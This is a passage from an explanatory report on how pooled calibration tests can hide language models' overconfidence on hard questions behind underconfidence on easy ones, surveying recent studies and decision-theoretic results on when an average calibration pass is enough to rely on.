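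The 2026 paper *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* criticises existing recalibration methods for relying on weak tests in which overconfident and underconfident errors cancel, and proposes a new method. It is concerned with high-stakes uses such as autonomous driving, where an overconfident model is dangerous. A driving system that is overconfident in heavy fog can pass such a test if it is underconfident enough in clear weather, because the test pools results from both conditions.

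The rarer a dangerous condition is, the less underconfidence elsewhere is needed to hide overconfidence in that condition, so the offset may be too small to notice. Suppose fog makes up 10% of the test, and the system's 90% interval for the distance to the car ahead covers the true distance only 60% of the time in fog. Coverage of 93.3% in clear weather is enough to bring overall coverage to 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% ≈ 90%.

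*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) provides evidence from real forecasts. It tested 14 large pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations. These models forecast series they were not trained on, such as traffic or electricity demand, several steps ahead. The study computed calibration error for all forecast steps together and then for each step separately. The per-step errors were on average 40% higher than the pooled error, because coverage that was too high at some steps offset coverage that was too low at others.

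The paper also proves that, under a mild continuity condition, a single correction curve can always bring the pooled error to zero. However, it proves that no such curve can bring the average error per step below half of the original difference between that average and the pooled error. It also constructs cases in which every curve that removes the pooled error worsens a conditional error, which compares coverage with the stated level among forecasts that predict similar values. The increase in this conditional error can be arbitrarily close to ½.

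Recalibration reduced the pooled error, which the marginal check measures, more than the other errors. The researchers fitted the recalibration curve on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on later ones. The pooled error fell by 37%, the average error per step by 19%, and the conditional error by 15%. Gains were largest for models whose errors mostly ran in one direction. One such model was Sundial, whose 80% intervals had covered only 40% of outcomes. Its pooled error fell by 58%. The Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models started with lower pooled errors, which fell by between 9% and 24%.

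In two cases, errors in opposite directions remained after recalibration. When the model Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, so its forecasts were too high. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, so its forecasts were too low. Both models looked well calibrated on standard measures because errors at the other end of their range had the opposite sign. After recalibration, the study's measure of this hidden error went from 0.041 to 0.038 for the pollution forecasts and from 0.040 to 0.038 for the traffic forecasts.

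## What language models' errors look like on hard and easy questions

In a marginal check, only underconfidence on some questions can cancel out overconfidence on others, so a model that is overconfident on every kind of question will fail. Whether a pass is likely to mislead in practice therefore depends on both the direction and size of language models' errors on each kind of question.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people in 1977, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. They were overconfident on questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were right, and underconfident on easier ones.

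### Six sets of questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. They ran every model on six sets of questions and asked for a probability between 0 and 1 with each answer.

The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions right. With the six sets weighted equally, the per-model figures in the paper's appendix average 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the gap depends somewhat on the mix of questions. A mean-gap check would detect the models' overall overconfidence under either weighting. The table gives the average over the 11 models for each set.

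| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rate a supplied answer, about half of which are false | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guess an age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
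| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college admission test | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the four sets with the lowest scores and underconfident on the two with the highest. Their average confidence was slightly higher on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although their accuracy was 36 points lower. Easier sets did not always show more underconfidence, since SciQ was a little easier than SAT-EN and showed less.

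For some models, these errors nearly cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 14 points overconfident on BoolQ, 8 points overconfident on HaluEval and 6 points underconfident on SAT-EN. It was only 2.5 points overconfident on average, with the six sets weighted equally.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 resembles Example A, where the system stated 80% whatever the difficulty. It stated 81% confidence on the logic puzzles and got 42% right, and it stated 84% on the reading questions and got 98% right. On a test with three reading questions for every logic puzzle, its average confidence would be 83.4% and its accuracy 83.7%. The mean gap would be almost zero, even though it got most of the puzzles wrong.

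Other models erred mostly in one direction. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15 points on the logic puzzles, 22 on the reading questions and 15 on SciQ. Its largest overconfidence on any set was under 2 points, so a pooled test would have detected its underconfidence.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Four of the 11 models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right, and none of the four was overconfident by more than 5 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. An evaluator who labelled the puzzles "hard" for every model would have grouped together models that differed widely in both accuracy and overconfidence.

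Michael and colleagues describe their comparison of difficulty across sets as post hoc, and the sets also differ in topic and format. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 answers that hedged with words such as "maybe", which may have been the answers the models were least sure of. With 86 puzzles, chance could move a model's accuracy by about 10 points either way, far less than the 39-point gap for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

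### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question asks for the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses an age, such as 78, and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age or the permitted error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

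Life tables published by the US Social Security Administration give the probability qᵢ that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. For someone who has already reached age a, the probability of reaching age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁).

If the model guesses age k with a permitted error of r years, the probability that it is right is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r.

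The life tables give the true probability for every question, which an evaluator normally cannot observe, so the researchers could compare it directly with the model's stated confidence.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the guess had to be within 1 year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by only 46 percentage points as the questions got easier, while the true probability rose by 82.

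Michael and colleagues measured this weak response with a regression for each model. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct, and regressed overconfidence (stated confidence minus true probability) on it. The slope is the hard-easy coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 means overconfidence rises by 5 percentage points when difficulty rises by 10.

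A model that makes nearly the best guess every time but states the same confidence on every question has a coefficient of about 1, because its chance of being right falls as the questions get harder while its confidence stays the same. If its confidence matches the true probability exactly, the coefficient is 0. Most of the models guessed well. The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%, and the models averaged between 53% and 55%, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 48%.

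| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Score | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
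| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The paper reports an average coefficient of 0.168 for reasoning models, which developers market as working through a problem before answering, and 0.732 for chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception among the chat models, with a coefficient close to o3's. Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence regardless of difficulty.

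o3 does very well on the marginal checks. Its average confidence is within 0.1 points of its average score, and its ECE is 0.029. But its coefficient of 0.189 implies that it is about 9 points overconfident on a question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, and about 6 points underconfident where the best guess has a 90% chance. A user could easily tell these cases apart, because they can see how wide the permitted range is.

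A slope can remain even when ECE is zero. Let c be the stated confidence and p the true probability, and suppose the system is auto-calibrated, so that p averages c among all questions given the same c. It follows that the covariance of c and p equals the variance of c. The slope of c on p is then

Cov(c, p) / Var(p) = Var(c) / Var(p) = r²,

where r is the correlation between c and p. If the system also makes nearly the best guesses, its hard-easy coefficient is about 1 − r².

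Michael and colleagues report average correlations of 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Auto-calibrated systems with those correlations would have coefficients of about 0.12 and 0.77 respectively, not far from the observed averages of 0.168 and 0.732. On this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the reasoning models' slope would remain even if their ECE fell to zero. Recalibration could not remove that remainder, because that would require their confidence to follow the true probability of each question more closely.

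LifeEval is an unusual task, and models may handle life expectancy differently from tax rules or medical questions. The life tables are also public, so some models may have learned them in training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check all 8,261 responses for signs of this, and it found strong evidence of specific knowledge of the tables in 22%. The share was 72% for DeepSeek-R1, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for o3, but almost zero for the Claude models and GPT-4o.

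The hard-easy effect persisted in the responses that showed no such evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a coefficient of 0.177 on 692 of these responses, almost the same as before, so memorised tables do not explain why it did better than most chat models. For o3 the coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412, but only 36 responses remained.

### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Michael and colleagues favour an explanation that psychologists have also given for the same effect in people. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, while confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so moves less. Accuracy therefore falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises faster as they get easier, which produces underconfidence. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) recounts other explanations for the human effect, including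 experimenter bias and statistical artefact. LifeEval is less open to the charge of statistical artefact because its difficulty measure is based on the life tables, not on whether a model's answers happened to be right.

Work on the internals of small models suggests how the noise might arise. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question to estimate how likely a model was to answer it correctly, then trained a linear probe (a simple formula) to predict that likelihood from the model's internal activations. In one model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

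The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. So these models had usable information about their own accuracy, but their stated confidence mostly did not reflect it. The mismatch was worse when a model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. This may not hold for larger models, since several reasoning models did well on LifeEval, where they also had to give their reasoning and confidence together.

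Some models also seem to judge poorly which problems are difficult. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and had them rate the difficulty of each task. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to some problems hurt performance most on those the models rated as easy. A model's own difficulty rating would therefore be a poor way to identify cases that need checking.

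### Language, task and prompt

Errors can also cancel between groups other than hard and easy questions, such as between languages, or even between answers that are on the same topic but have different reasoning traces.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families in more than 100 languages. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, which users do not see. On multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where they describe it as underconfident. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% elsewhere.

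A pooled test would detect Aya's miscalibration, because the errors all have the same sign. LLaMA3 could pass even without cancellation if the test were mostly English, because its errors in other languages would carry little weight. Pooled ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the ECEs of the parts, provided the bins are the same. In a test that was 95% English, LLaMA3's pooled ECE would therefore be at most 0.95 × 4.6% + 0.05 × 23.1% ≈ 5.5%.

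LLaMA3's errors may also differ in direction from one non-English language to another. In Chinese it got 23% of the questions right and had an ECE of 42%. Underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 23%, because confidence cannot fall below zero. Either LLaMA3 was badly overconfident on many Chinese questions or the reported ECE is wrong.

The difference in ECE between English and other languages was smaller in models trained on more languages. Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, had an average ECE 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. For Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, the difference was 1.6 points.

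The audit of small open-weight models by Karmakar and Chatterjee shows severe overconfidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten answer choices. The five main models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, a gap that any marginal check on this benchmark would detect. ECE for stated confidence was almost the same size, from 0.61 to 0.78, which can only happen if nearly all the error is overconfidence. The overconfidence appeared under every prompt wording that produced enough usable replies, and it remained when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

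On four easier benchmarks, the audit compared the ECE of stated confidence with the ECE of token probabilities. The difference ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30. Its sign shows which score was worse calibrated, not whether the model was underconfident or overconfident.

Changing the prompt can also turn an easy task into a hard one. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text to be classified, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models on both single-sentence tasks. To stay calibrated, a model would have to lower its stated confidence by the same amount. A calibration result from one prompt layout may therefore not hold for users who write their prompts differently.

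### Models released in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions of four types. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models included several released in early 2026.

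One of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The underconfidence was far too small to offset the overconfidence, and the model's pooled ECE was 0.344, the worst in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069. It was underconfident on all four question types, so its errors could not cancel between them.

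The unknowable questions reverse the usual hard-easy pattern. A human volunteer with internet access got only 28% of them right, yet the best models were underconfident on them. These models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four answers, but were right more often than that. Overconfidence on hard questions may therefore depend on whether a model can recognise that it does not know the answer. A model is less likely to recognise this on a logic puzzle that looks solvable than on a question about a kiosk.

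Results for models from mid-2026 vary by task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by AI agents, with the relevant evidence either presented cleanly or buried in other material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers. With clean evidence, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. With buried evidence, its confidence averaged 98.4% and 81.4% were right, and its few less confident answers were also overconfident. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. Neither model showed overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others, which can cancel out when results are pooled.

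The same two models did better on another task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measured mean confidence minus balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on real portraits and the accuracy on generated ones. The difference was +0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and −5.7 points for Fable 5. Some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points.

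GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore almost perfectly calibrated on average for portraits and about 16 points overconfident when answering questions from documents. The portrait average could still hide overconfidence on real faces and underconfidence on generated ones, or the reverse.

On much harder problems, stated confidence still carries some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then stated a probability of success for each and attempted the 87 that survived an audit. When a problem it solved was paired with one it did not, the solved problem had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure measures only how well the model ranked the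 problems. Adding 20 points to every probability would not have changed it, so it shows neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four agents made similar predictions over the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. An evaluator should therefore not assume that one model's errors resemble another's, even when their forecasts are similar.

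Developers sometimes report how often a model abstains, which is a coarser measure than calibration. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Such figures measure how often a model answers, but not whether the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

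### Intervals for quantities

Language models' numerical intervals have so far erred mostly by being too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, 11 models gave 90% intervals for 1,000 quantities reported in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. Even after searching for information, none reached 90% coverage, so all 11 fail a pooled coverage check. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

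*LLMs are Overconfident* found a larger shortfall with smaller and older models, whose 99% intervals contained the true order of magnitude about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly improved coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals covered 63% of answers when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%. The paper suggests that the models reason as if from only a slice of the possible values, without the tails, which would explain why coverage stops rising with the requested confidence level.

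One of *QuantSightBench*'s coverage breakdowns groups questions by the size of the true answer, which makes it misleading as a calibration test. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Even a perfect forecaster can fail a test that selects cases by their outcomes. If a quantity follows a standard normal distribution, the correct 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and covers none of the outcomes above 2. Very large quantities may well be harder to forecast, but this breakdown cannot separate that difficulty from the effect of selecting on the answer.

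A second breakdown, by number of search rounds, avoids this problem because each model finished searching before giving its interval. Averaged over the models, coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The researchers think this is because harder questions led the models to search more. The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, but not wide enough.

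Coverage is below 90% in all of these groups, so the errors do not cancel. They could cancel if a developer recalibrated the intervals on the pool. *LLMs are Overconfident* tests a correction of this kind, which moves both ends of every interval outwards by the same amount, an amount chosen using a separate set of graded questions. This correction brought coverage on new questions close to the stated level for every model. If a developer widened the *QuantSightBench* intervals in this way until average coverage reached 90%, coverage would probably be above 90% on the one-round questions and below 90% on the five-round questions.

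## When a pass on average is enough to rely on

Suppose a company wants to digitise a million old invoices. A model reads the amount on each one and states its confidence. A program accepts every reading with a stated confidence of at least 75% and sends the rest to a person. Before using the model, the company tests it on a random sample from the same archive. The company cares only about how many wrong amounts end up in its accounts.

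Hidden differences between easy and hard invoices cause this company no avoidable harm. The program receives only the stated confidence, so it can't tell the two kinds apart and treats invoices with the same number alike. Only the total number of errors matters, because one wrong amount does about as much harm as another. The archive contains the same mix of invoices as the test, so the system in Example A, which states 80% for everything but gets 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones right, would produce the 200 errors per 1,000 invoices that the company was told to expect.

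### What a calibrated number guarantees

This favourable case rests on a theorem in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025). A user sees a stated probability p and picks an action whose payoff depends on the outcome. The simplest policy is to take p at face value and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. If the probabilities are auto-calibrated, no other policy that uses only p does better on average. Conversely, if taking p at face value is the best such policy for every possible set of payoffs, the probabilities are auto-calibrated.

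The first half is easy to prove. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff of action a when the system's answer is right, and u(a, 0) the payoff when it is wrong. Among the cases stated at p, a share p turn out right, so action a earns an average of

p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

A user who takes p at face value maximises exactly this quantity, at every value of p.

Such a user can also work out the average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that calibrated confidence in a model's top answer is equivalent to a guarantee about one type of decision. The user either accepts the answer, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or says "I don't know", with a fixed loss. For Example A's system, accepting has an average loss of 0.2, so the user should accept whenever the loss from declining is higher. The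 guarantee covers averages over random cases, not individual decisions, and it assumes that the losses do not depend on the kind of case.

A mean gap of zero does not guarantee even this. In Example B, 60% of the answers stated at 70% confidence are right, as are all of those stated at 90%. Suppose a user gains 35 points by acting on a right answer and loses 65 by acting on a wrong one, so that acting gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 65%. Trusting the stated confidence, the user acts on the 500 answers stated at 70% and scores 300 × 35 − 200 × 65 = −2,500 points on them, compared with zero for ignoring them.

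A flat PIT histogram can also not be enough when there are more than two outcomes. In Gneiting and Ranjan's three-outcome example, the forecaster always gives the lowest outcome a 50% chance, but that outcome occurs 75% of the time after one forecast and 25% after the other. Someone who should act when that outcome's chance is at least 60% would never act, and so would miss every case where it is 75%. To be relied on, forecasts therefore need to pass a check for auto-calibration.

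### What a small calibration error can cost

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so recent work has tried to express calibration error as a loss to the user. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, study a choice between two actions with a threshold τ. The loss is τ if the user acts when they should not, and 1 − τ if they fail to act when they should. They prove that the average loss from trusting the stated number exceeds that of the best policy using only that number by at most ECE. In Example B, the extra loss is 0.025 per answer on this scale, below the ECE of 0.10.

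Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, cover every decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that any such user could gain, on average, if someone recalibrated the numbers first. It satisfies

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

An ECE of 0.03 therefore means the worst user's loss is between 0.0009 and 0.06. A particular user may lose nothing. For example, if events forecast at 40% happen 20% of the time and events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time, ECE is 0.2, but someone who acts on forecasts above 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts.

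CDL is hard to estimate. If a system gives every answer a slightly different number, such as 71.3% or 71.4%, each number has only one outcome. A policy chosen in hindsight can match every number to its outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated system looks bad. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no measure can both bound the loss of every user who acts on the exact number and fall to zero as the sample from a calibrated system grows. The problem is milder for systems that state only round figures, because many answers share each figure.

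Researchers have found two ways around the problem. Rossellini and colleagues compare the user only with sensible policies, in which a higher number never makes action less likely. Their cutoff calibration error multiplies the average gap in a range of stated probabilities by the share of cases in that range, and takes the largest absolute value over all ranges. The loss from trusting the number then exceeds that of the best sensible policy by at most twice this error. Bairaktari and colleagues object that limiting the policies rests on assumptions about the system that are hard to verify. They change the user's behaviour instead, and their measure's guarantee holds for users who, roughly speaking, round the stated number before acting on it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a third measure, rankECE, with the same two aims.

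These measures improve the marginal check but do not make it conditional, because calibration measures typically ignore the features of the case, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes. Example A's system, whose ECE is zero, also scores zero on CDL and cutoff calibration error. A certifier could truthfully report that no user would do better by using the system's 80% in any way other than trusting it.

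### When the case mix changes

The invoice archive stays the same, but people choose which cases to bring to most systems. If they answer easy questions themselves and consult the system when they are stuck, hard questions will be more common in use than in the test. Suppose users of Example A's system stop asking it three-quarters of the easy questions. For every 500 hard questions there are now 125 easy ones, so the hard share rises from 50% to 80%.

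With a hard share of h, the share of right answers among those stated at 80% is

0.65h + 0.95(1 − h) = 0.95 − 0.30h.

At h = 0.8 this is 71%, and it is 65% if people consult the system only on hard questions, even though the system has not changed and the test was done correctly.

Acting only when stated confidence is above 75% makes sense when a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains. The table uses a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, and gives the result per 1,000 answers.

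| Hard share | Right at "80%" | Net result of acting on all | Net result of acting only on easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as tested | 80% | +200 | +400 |
| 67% | 75% | 0 | +267 |
| 80% | 71% | −160 | +160 |
| 100% | 65% | −400 | 0 |

A user who acts on every answer starts to lose overall once more than two-thirds of the questions are hard. The stated confidence stays at 80%, so the user can't tell from it that this has happened.

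A stated confidence can become inaccurate when the mix of cases that receive that number changes. If a system states 60% for some answers and 90% for others, users can bring more of the 60% cases without making either number less accurate, as long as the mix within each group stays the same.

The mix can also change because people exploit the errors. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, describe a bank that forecasts applicants' creditworthiness. If its forecasts pass the PIT check and applicants come from the tested population, at most 25% of its approvals go to unqualified customers. But people whose scores the bank overestimates have more reason to apply. If only those people apply, every approval goes to an unqualified customer, and the bank loses 3 units on each.

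The same paper compares what average and individual calibration guarantee for losses that only rise, or only fall, as the forecast quantity increases. Under average calibration, at most 2/k of cases have an actual loss at least k times what the user expects from the forecast. Under individual calibration, the bound is 1/k. Losses at least ten times the expected size therefore occur in at most 20% of cases under average calibration and 10% under individual calibration.

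Where each bound applies matters more than the factor of two between them. The 2/k bound is an average over the tested population, so it stops applying when that population changes, whereas the 1/k bound holds for each input separately, whoever applies. In simulations, forecasters trained towards individual calibration earned the bank less than ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but much more when customers exploited the forecaster's errors. A user whose mix of cases is stable may therefore have no reason to accept lower returns in exchange for conditional accuracy.

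### Who bears the loss

Even with the tested mix, the +200 in the table's first row combines gains and losses that may fall on different people. Acting on the 500 easy answers gains 400, and acting on the 500 hard ones loses 200. A single company that receives both comes out ahead, but if the answers concern different policyholders, those with unusual policies lose 200 in total, and the others' gains do not compensate them.

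Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* with a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. If no more than 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for everyone under 25. They observe that a young patient gets no comfort from someone else's highly precise prediction.

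Relying on the stated number can also harm people it seems to describe well. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of another subgroup do. If the hospital operated whenever the stated risk was above 50%, it would send everyone in the group to surgery, even though its forecast of total cancers would be correct.

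A single user who cares only about the total can also lose if errors on hard questions do more damage. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 5 points on a hard question and 3 on an easy one. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the average penalty is 4 points, so a user who relies on that average and the stated 80% expects to break even over 1,000 questions: 800 − 200 × 4 = 0. But 175 of the 200 errors are on hard questions, so the actual result is 800 − 175 × 5 − 25 × 3 = −150. Users can safely treat answers with the same stated confidence alike only if the stakes are also the same.

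### When the user knows more than the number

In the tested mix, a user who can recognise hard questions and knows the system's accuracy on them would act only on the easy ones, earning 400 instead of 200. The stated confidence cannot lead anyone to this policy because it is 80% for both easy and hard questions.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, split a user's avoidable loss into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to hidden differences. Recalibration removes only the first part. For the second they give bounds that depend on the decision threshold t, the observed accuracy c at the stated number, and the variance V of the true probabilities behind it. With D for the sum of what a right answer gains and a wrong one loses, and c at or above t, the loss per answer lies between

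D × [V − (1 − c)(c − t)], or zero if that is negative, and

½ D × [√(V + (c − t)²) − (c − t)].

In Example A, the true probabilities are 15 points above or below 80%, so V = 0.15² = 0.0225. With t = 0.75 and D = 4, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.22. The actual loss is 0.20 per answer, which accounts for the missing 200 points over 1,000 answers.

The loss depends heavily on the user's threshold for acting. With a threshold of 60%, acting is right for both easy and hard questions, so the user gains nothing by telling them apart. The risk is greatest when the stated confidence is close to the threshold. A user whose threshold is far from the stated confidence may therefore be safe, but confirming this requires some idea of how much accuracy varies between kinds of case, which the marginal check does not measure.

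Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates with six pre-trained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration closely predicted the gain from recalibration (r² = 0.88), while ECE predicted it very poorly. Their estimate of the loss from hidden differences explained about half the variation in the additional gain from further training after recalibration, while ECE and other standard metrics explained at most a tenth. Methods that also used the content of the text improved on a simple recalibration method, but more elaborate recalibration methods did not.

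Users often also have their own opinion about a case. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study people who combine an AI system's confidence with their own. A sensible person becomes more willing to act when either confidence rises. The paper proves that in infinitely many situations, every policy that follows this rule falls short of the best one, even though the system is perfectly calibrated. The system's confidence is right on average over what users believe, but among the cases that a particular user doubts, higher system confidence may go with a lower chance of being right. Calibrating the system separately at each level of the user's own confidence is enough to prevent this.

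*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment that the same two researchers ran with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red. They then saw an AI system's confidence and could change their guess. As in Example A, the confidence was perfectly calibrated on average, but the system gave each confidence number to some piles with more red cards than the number implied and to some with fewer.

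Three groups used the same AI system, but the researchers biased the cards shown to two of them. In one group, the visible cards hid the difference between the pile and the AI's number. Participants in this group who started with the wrong guess ended with the best one less often than those in the other groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Recalibrating the AI against participants' own confidence improved results by only about 2 points. The bias also changed the quality of participants' own evidence, so the 15-point gap may not be due entirely to how well that evidence fitted the AI's confidence. Still, the same calibrated system was clearly more useful to some people than to others, and a marginal check of its confidence would have given the same result for every group.

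### Deciding from the intended use

A pooled test of auto-calibration is enough if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Will the person or program that acts on the stated number have nothing else to go on?
2. Does an error at a given stated confidence cost the same for every kind of case?
3. Will the blend of cases behind each number stay as it was in the test, even after people learn what the system is good at?
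4. Do the people who bear the errors care only about the total?

If the answer to any of the four questions is no, conditional checks are required for the kinds of case that question concerns. The invoice company can answer yes to all four, but the insurance clerk cannot, because the clerk can see that a policy is unusual, probably consults the system more often about unusual policies, and passes any error on to a single policyholder.

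## Choosing which kinds of case to test separately

When a pooled test is not enough, the evaluator has to decide how to divide the cases. The insurance clerk wants separate results for standard and unusual policies. The cases could be divided in many other ways, some of which would make a perfectly calibrated system look badly miscalibrated.

### Dividing cases by how they turned out

Testing a system's calibration separately on its right and wrong answers would be an obvious mistake, because every fallible system would look overconfident on the wrong ones. Other versions of this mistake are harder to spot.

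Suppose a system has a true 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and states 80% confidence every time. An evaluator who does not know this wants to find the hard questions. They run the system five times on each question and call a question hard if at most three of the five answers are right. By the binomial distribution, about 263 questions get the label. The share of right answers in their runs is

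(1 × 0.0064 + 2 × 0.0512 + 3 × 0.2048) / (5 × 0.2627) = 0.55,

and for the other 737 questions it is

(4 × 0.4096 + 5 × 0.3277) / (5 × 0.7373) = 0.89.

The system now seems to be 25 points overconfident on hard questions and 9 points underconfident on the rest, although the questions do not differ at all. The evaluator labeled questions "hard" because the system had bad luck on them, then counted the same bad luck again when grading the answers.

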